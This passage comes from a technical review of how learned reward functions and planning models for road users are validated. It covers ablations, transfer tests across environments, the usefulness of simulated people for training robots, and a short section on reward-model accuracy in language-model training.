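The three versions of the new method use the same reward and the same four policies. Replacing a single depth with weights that vary within a round raised accuracy from 0.610 to 0.647 in the crossing game and from 0.654 to 0.718 on the highway. These increases are 38 and 72 per cent, respectively, of the total gain over standard adversarial IRL. The rest of the gain could come from a different reward, the limit on depth, or training several policies together.

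The rewards changed little between the two methods. For each player, Kim and colleagues correlated the new method's reward with the one from standard adversarial IRL, across all actions in the recorded situations. The correlation averaged about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. Repeat runs of a single method gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 in the crossing game and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway. Changing the method therefore altered the highway reward about as much as rerunning the same method did. It altered the crossing-game reward slightly more, and this difference was consistent for most players.

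These correlations suggest that the planning model produced most of the gain, but they don't prove it, because a small difference in reward can reverse a close decision. Accuracy is also a poor guide to the reward. In the crossing game, three runs of the full method had accuracies between 0.643 and 0.651, although their rewards correlated at only 0.80. Some of this variation may be harmless, but we can't tell how much from accuracy.

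#### Is the router measuring foresight?

The router may improve accuracy without giving a better account of planning, because it learns directly from what people did. When a car was next to them on the road, players in the crossing game waited 36 per cent of the time. In the same situations, the policies with depths of 2 and 3 waited 35 to 42 per cent of the time, and those with depths of 5 and 10 waited 22 to 25 per cent. A router that favours the shallower policies near cars will therefore match people's waiting better, whether or not people think less far ahead there. One way to check is to train four policies with the same depth but different random starting points, then fit a router to them. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from having several policies to choose from.

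Depth is also partly a training setting. If each policy's estimate of later rewards were exact, all four depths would give the same training signal on average. The differences between the policies therefore depend on errors in these estimates, so foresight alone can't explain them.

The researchers also looked for evidence outside the games by comparing inferred planning depth with players' anxiety and motor impulsivity. In the crossing game, the inferred depth varied less for more anxious players (correlation −0.30). But when the researchers simulated players whose mix of depths never responded to the situation and estimated their depths in the same way, the correlation was still −0.24. The link with anxiety therefore doesn't show that people adjust how far they plan from moment to moment. The evidence for a link between motor impulsivity and depth on the highway held up better under this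 kind of check, but the measure of depth it used varied a lot between training runs.

### When walking has the higher reward but people wait

Kim and colleagues divided the situations in the crossing game into ten groups, according to whether the player was on a road and how close the nearest cars were. In all ten groups, the learned reward was higher on average for walking forwards than for waiting, for both IRL methods and all three training runs. But players waited more often than they walked forwards in six of the groups, and the full method's policy did the same in four of those six.

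This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the reward scores a single step, while a choice also depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose walking forwards has an immediate reward of 1 and waiting has a reward of 0, but walking carries a 20 per cent risk of a collision with a reward of −10. Walking then has an expected total reward of 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, so waiting is better. The result does show that the learned reward doesn't just record the actions people took. It still contains information about those actions, since players were more likely to walk forwards when the reward favoured it more.

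But the policy may wait because of a collision penalty the researchers set by hand rather than because of the learned reward. During training, they added rewards from the simulator at the end of each round. In the crossing game, these were up to 100 for success, as low as −100 for a collision, and −10 for running out of time. On the highway, a collision earned −50. Training a policy on the learned reward alone would show whether it still waits.

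The way the game records time may also contribute. A waiting step lasts 0.1 seconds and a walking step lasts 0.4. If walking earns 1 per step and waiting earns 0.3, walking earns more per step, but four waiting steps take the same 0.4 seconds and earn 1.2. The researchers also removed the waiting before each round's first movement from the training data, which left less evidence that people choose to wait.

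### What models without a reward can do

If a model without a reward function gets the same score, the score isn't evidence that people have the learned reward. Behaviour cloning had higher next-action accuracy than every IRL model in both games, and it matched the players' action rates at least as well as the full method. On the highway, however, cloning and the time-to-collision rule scored only as well as always predicting no action. The full method did slightly better than cloning on success and clearing rates, but in the crossing game the difference is too small to mean much.

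A reward-based model can also beat behaviour cloning without having the right reward. In Wang and colleagues' study of 34 real crossings, behaviour cloning had an average displacement error of 5.92 metres, compared with 2.87 metres for the best model with a hand-written reward. Behaviour cloning did worse even though it was tested on the same encounters it was trained on. But it learned only from those 34 recordings, whereas the reward-based agents could practise in simulation from many other starting positions. That extra practice, rather than the reward, may explain part of the difference.

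The same study shows why it helps to change one thing at a time. Giving the agents imprecise vision reduced the average error from 5.17 to 4.60 metres without changing the reward. Adding limits on movement reduced the error much further, but it also changed the reward, which includes the penalty for changing speed. The further improvement therefore can't be credited to either change alone.

A fair baseline should therefore get the same practice in simulation as the reward-based model. GAIL, which also trains in simulation, is one option. Kim and colleagues found it less accurate than standard adversarial IRL in both games. Another useful baseline would be an agent trained only on the simulator's end-of-round rewards. If it avoided cars as well as the full model, the full model's success at avoiding them could not be credited to the learned reward.

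### Controls that separate the parts

Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 0.55 to 0.65 by changing both the reward and the planning model. To find out why, researchers need two more tests, one of the new reward with the old planning model and one of the old reward with the new planning model. If the first scores 0.56 and the second 0.64, the planning model explains nearly all of the gain. If both score 0.55, the new reward and planning model help only when used together.

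A researcher who has learned a reward from one person can vary it simply by substituting a reward learned from someone else. The researcher trains a policy on the substitute with the same planning model and tests it on the first person's encounters. If the score doesn't fall, the test provides no evidence that the original reward captures anything specific to the first person.

These comparisons work only if each policy pursues its reward. Suppose the trained agent collects 40 units of learned reward per encounter, and an agent that follows a simple rule collects 55. If the planning model assumes that people maximise their reward, the training has failed, so the trained agent's behaviour reveals little about the reward. If the planning model allows noisy choices, researchers should instead check that the policy is as noisy as the model predicts.

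Another check is to train new policies from scratch on the learned reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a learned reward can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new one. They studied rewards learned from people's preferences rather than recorded behaviour, but adversarial IRL also trains the policy and reward together, so it may have the same problem.

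The table lists the main controls and whether Kim and colleagues ran them.

| Control | Did the study run it? |
|---|---|
| Keep the planning model and vary the reward | Partly, by removing the shaping term from standard adversarial IRL |
| Keep the reward and vary the planning model | Yes, with different depths and different ways of combining them |
| Include baselines without a reward | Yes, including behaviour cloning, GAIL and a time-to-collision rule |
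| Check that the policy maximises the learned reward | No, it tested the policies trained alongside the reward, which also received the simulator's rewards |
| Repeat the training | Yes, usually three times |

In matched runs, removing the shaping term made little difference to accuracy, which rose from 0.544 to 0.551 in the crossing game and from 0.624 to 0.646 on the highway. This is a weak test of the reward, because the two versions learned similar rewards. It would also be hard to check whether the full method maximises its reward, because the router combines the policies to match recorded actions, and the combination may not be optimal for any reward.

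However, errors in the simulated traffic are less of a concern in this study than in most traffic research, because the agents played the same games as the people, against cars that follow fixed rules. One difference remained on the highway, where players lost control of the car for 0.2 seconds during a lane change and the agents did not.

### Validating the reward and planning model together

An engineer who always uses the reward and planning model together might argue that there is no need to separate them. A simulated cyclist is useful if it brakes when real cyclists brake, whether that is due to the reward or the planning model. This is a good argument for testing the combination, which sometimes works better with a reward that would be wrong on its own.

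Suppose the planning model always reacts half a second too late. Exaggerating the penalty for coming close to a pedestrian could make the simulated cyclist brake earlier and cancel out the delay. The correct penalty would then produce worse rollouts. But if the engineer later fixed the delay and kept the exaggerated penalty, the cyclist would brake too early. The result of a joint test therefore applies only to the combination tested, including any constants or simulator rewards added during training. It also doesn't show that real cyclists care as much about keeping their distance as the exaggerated penalty implies.

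Kim and colleagues likewise treat the learned reward only as a description of one player in one environment. Their results support the claim that the combined model imitates the players better than standard adversarial IRL does. But they also interpret the inferred depth as a measure of how far ahead people plan. That interpretation concerns only one part of the model, so a good joint score isn't enough to support it.

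## Does a passing score carry over to new settings and uses?

A reward and planning model that pass a joint test may still fail in a new setting. Test encounters usually come from the same streets and kinds of people as the training data, but people often want a reward function to predict behaviour after a change, such as a new traffic island or a wider cycle path. Without such a change, a copied policy would often be enough.

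A transfer test checks this directly. The researcher learns a reward in one environment, then changes the layout or the way the environment responds to actions. The next step is to train a new policy on the learned reward in the changed environment and measure the result. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by the loss in the worst environment:

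transfer error = max over environments (best possible total − total earned by the new policy)

Both totals count the true reward plus a bonus for varied choices that matches a planning model with some noise. If the new policy loses nothing on two street layouts and 3 units on a third, the transfer error is 3, although the average loss is 1.

This formula requires the true reward, so it works only for artificial experts. To test transfer with people, researchers must also record them in the changed environment, then compare the new policy with those recordings by path distance and decision accuracy.

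### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues reported three transfer tests in 2017. They trained experts on known rewards and hid those rewards from the learning algorithm. The learned reward could depend only on the state in one version of their method, and also on the action in another.

The smallest test used random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which acting in one particular state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version recovered this reward, apart from a constant, and an agent trained on it still behaved optimally after the researchers changed how actions led from state to state. The version that used actions learned a shaped reward, and an agent trained on it did only slightly better in the changed environments than one acting at random.

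In the next test, an agent had to reach a goal in a maze. The only open route went round the left side of a wall during training and round the right side in the test. The agent reached the goal consistently with the state-only reward, but not with the rewards that used actions, because those favored the now-blocked route.

The last test used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that had learned to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table shows average scores over five runs.

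| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on the state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on a state-only reward from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
| Old policy, copied with GAIL | −58.8 |

The state-only reward closed about half the gap between the copied policy and the policy trained on the true reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which it had not done in any recording.

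A researcher who chose by ordinary imitation scores would have rejected the state-only reward, the only one that worked after the environment changed. On each of four standard control tasks with no change of environment, the version that used actions scored higher than the state-only version. On the standard ant task, GAIL scored 1,358.7 and the state-only version scored 1,089.3.

A state-only reward isn't always the right choice, because it is guaranteed to transfer only if the true reward depends on the state alone. A cyclist who dislikes braking hard, for example, has a reward that depends on the action, and a state-only reward would leave this dislike out.

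### Choosing where to record

Demonstrations from varied environments narrow down the reward, so Villin and colleagues let the learning algorithm choose the environment for each new demonstration. It first tries every available environment to roughly estimate the reward. After that, it picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for transfer.

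The method's transfer error provably falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments are available. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the researcher knows how noisily the expert chooses. If the assumed noise is wrong, the guarantee has an extra error term.

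A researcher with a driving simulator could use this approach by changing the road for each volunteer. A researcher with a camera above one junction can't change the road, but could still choose to film next at a junction that differs from it in a useful way.

Failing a transfer test doesn't prove that the reward is wrong. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the error in the new setting into error in the learned reward and error in the estimate of how the new environment responds to actions. If a simulated cyclist brakes too late on a wet path, the reward may put too little weight on safety, or the simulator may give the tyres too much grip. Measuring real braking distances on a wet path would help show which is at fault.

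### Recent tests with games, robots and road users

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports one of the clearest recent tests, which uses the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers learned rewards from preferences about driving on one track, then used them to train new agents on a track that the preference data did not cover. Agents trained with the paper's own method averaged lap times 1.4 seconds shorter than those trained with a standard method, and 0.4 seconds shorter than those trained on the default reward. The advantage may be larger, because the averages leave out laps of over half an hour, which only agents trained on the other rewards had. However, lap time measures speed, so these results don't show whether the agents drive like people.

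In the real-robot tests reported in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), what a robot had learned on one task helped it learn related tasks, whereas starting from a behaviour-cloned policy made later learning worse than starting from scratch. But the robots also kept what they had learned about recognising objects and how objects move, which the paper describes as the most plausible source of the benefit. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the reward itself carries over.

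Recent tests with road users tend to transfer an existing policy to the new setting instead of training a new one on a learned reward. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a driver model trained at one intersection and tested at another. At the second intersection, it matched the distributions of five interaction characteristics more closely than an existing model trained on data from that intersection. Training it for one pass through the local data improved the match further. The model was trained to imitate recorded drivers and then improved through reinforcement learning, but it doesn't infer a reward from their behaviour.

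*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated pedestrian with imprecise vision and delayed reactions, trained on a hand-written reward. The policy worked on unfamiliar maps, and extra training brought it closer to local traffic norms. The original training deliberately varied the traffic, which may explain the transfer just as well as the reward does.

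Comparing scores between places can also be misleading. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* describes driving policies adapted from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh with a single reward function. The adapted policies did much better than the original, but according to the paper, its realism scores depend on the city. A lower score in Boston than in Pittsburgh therefore would not show that the model suits Boston less well. Comparing the model with one trained on Boston data would be more informative.

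None of these three traffic studies learned a reward from road users and trained a new policy on it elsewhere. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* cites a closer test, a 2023 route-choice study by Zhao and Liang in which learned rewards predicted trips to destinations missing from the training data. A new destination is a smaller change than a new street layout. The review adds that a reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference instead of local conditions such as congestion. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, also warns that learned rewards may not transfer to different road shapes or traffic densities.

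### Simulated people as training partners for robots

A model may also have to serve a new purpose, such as simulating people to train robots. Engineers usually judge these simulations by how closely they resemble human data. In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested whether this resemblance predicts how useful a model is for training.

They built eight models of highway drivers and six of a person handing over an object, none with a learned reward function. Three of the driver models follow standard traffic formulas, three are neural networks trained to copy recorded drivers, and two accelerate and steer at random. Two of the handover models follow simple geometric rules, and the other four learn from recorded hand movements.

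For each model, the researchers trained a simulated robot to interact with people that the model controlled. The highway robot was a car that had to drive fast without crashing, and the handover robot was a hand that had to reach the object. The researchers then refitted the models to separate recordings and tested each robot against all the models for its task. They measured a model's usefulness by the average reward its robot earned in these tests.

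The similarity measures compare whole distributions of movements, not individual encounters. For each measure, the researchers selected the model that it rated best and calculated the regret:

regret = (R_best − R_chosen) / (R_best − R_worst)

R is the usefulness of a model. If R is 25 for the most useful model, 15 for the least useful and 20 for the selected one, the regret is 0.5. The table gives the range of regrets for each measure because most measures depend on how the researchers summarise the movements as numbers.

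| Measure | What it compares | Highway regret | Handover regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | Overall difference between the distributions | 0.00–0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density | How closely simulated movements cluster around human ones | 0.01–0.85 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Coverage | How much of the human range the model reproduces | 0.00–0.61 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Pairwise distance gap | Difference in variety | 0.01–0.85 | 0.00–1.00 |
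| Average feature divergence | Distributions of features such as speed and acceleration | 0.00 | 1.00 |

No measure was reliable in both tasks. Fréchet distance selected the least useful handover model in all 14 versions of the calculation. Average feature divergence selected the most useful highway model but the least useful handover model, which was also one of the two that looked most human to the researchers.

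#### The driver model that crashed in 63 per cent of runs

The highway results also show that a good similarity score may be a poor guide to safety. The average divergence in this table covers speed, acceleration, and the distance and relative speed to the car ahead. Lower values mean a closer match to human drivers.

| Driver model | Average divergence | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
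| Simple neural network | 0.03 | 63% | 75% |
| Random | 0.05 | 91% | 52% |
| Random, wider steering | 0.06 | 98% | 87% |
| Neural network with several possible actions | 0.10 | 49% | 41% |
| Neural network with memory | 0.15 | 45% | 5% |
| Gipps formula | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| Krauß formula | 0.29 | 0% | 0% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.31 | 0.1% | 0% |

The simple neural network matched the human distributions best, but it crashed in 63 per cent of runs. Even the random drivers scored better than the three formulas, which almost never crashed. One likely reason is that this divergence penalises a model more for missing speeds at which people drive than for adding speeds at which they don't. The random drivers with narrower steering averaged only 17 metres per second, compared with 31 for people, but their speeds varied enough to cover the human range. The Intelligent Driver Model averaged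 28 metres per second but scored worse on speed because it varied too little.

However, the simple neural network was also the most useful for training the robot car. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its dangerous driving gave the car practice in difficult situations. Difficulty alone can't explain the result, because the random drivers crashed even more often and were poor for training.

The choice of tests may have helped the neural network too. Five of the eight kinds of driver crashed in more than 44 per cent of runs, so the average reward favours robots that can cope with crashing traffic. But human-like training wasn't best in safer traffic either. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the robot trained with that model earned 26.9, and robots trained with five of the other models earned more. We don't know which robot would do best among real drivers, because all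 the tests used simulated ones.

The study shows that a model's resemblance to people doesn't always match its usefulness for training, so engineers need to test usefulness directly. This also applies to simulated people with learned rewards, because a robot in training responds only to their behaviour. The study doesn't show that path distance or decision accuracy would select bad training partners, since it used neither learned rewards nor measures that compare matching encounters.

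### Accurate reward models that train language models badly

Developers of language models have a similar problem. They train a reward model on preferences between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. They usually test the reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of new pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar scores. A language model improved more slowly with this reward model than with less accurate ones, because small differences in score gave it little to learn from. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models and found that the correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes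 negative. Both studies used another reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 for accuracy on one benchmark, but 0.95 for a score that also checks the reward model's reasons. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the mismatch between accuracy and the trained language model's quality the "proxy gap", and reports that its own benchmark predicts that quality better than others do. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), accuracy strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but how well the reward model works in training also depends on whether it comes from the same model family as the language model.

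### How much error each use can tolerate

Traffic models also have different uses, and each one determines which errors matter.

| Use | Errors to keep small | Errors that matter less | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a vehicle avoid a road user | Position when they pass, missed crossings | Position when nobody is near | Probabilities of rare, dangerous actions |
| Predicting the effect of a new street layout | Frequency of near misses, who goes first | One person's exact path | Recordings from a street with that layout |
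| Training a robot | Behaviour that teaches the robot bad habits | Differences from people that don't affect the robot's learning | The robot's performance with real people |
| Finding out what people value | Relative weights in the reward | Small path errors | Varied environments and other planning models |

Suppose an automated vehicle plans to pass a cyclist with a gap of 1.5 metres and must leave at least 1 metre. The gap is still wide enough if, at the moment of passing, the cyclist is up to half a metre closer sideways than the model predicted. The researcher should therefore report how often the cyclist is closer than this, instead of an average displacement error, because an average of 0.3 metres doesn't show whether the model meets the limit.

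For decisions, the tolerance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose failing to predict that a pedestrian will step out is 100 times as harmful as braking for one who waits. Two models each make 10 mistakes in 100 encounters, so both are 90 per cent accurate. The first brakes unnecessarily ten times, for a total harm of 10 units. The second brakes unnecessarily five times and misses five crossings, for a total of 505 units.

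With these penalties, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability that the pedestrian will step out is above 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. The model therefore has to distinguish a probability of 0.5 per cent from one of 2 per cent. Decision accuracy can't test this if it counts only the pedestrian's most likely choice, which is to wait in both cases.

A city comparing two street layouts can tolerate some prediction errors that affect both. Suppose cameras record near misses in 4 per cent of encounters on the present street, while the model predicts 6 per cent there and 3 per cent with the new layout. The real rate with the new layout will be 2 per cent if the model exaggerates both rates by the same factor, but 1 per cent if it adds 2 percentage points to both. Held-out encounters from the present street can't show which is right, but recordings from a street that already has the new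 layout could, preferably one in the same city, since the study of automated vehicles in four cities found that pedestrians and vehicles compete much more in some places than in others.
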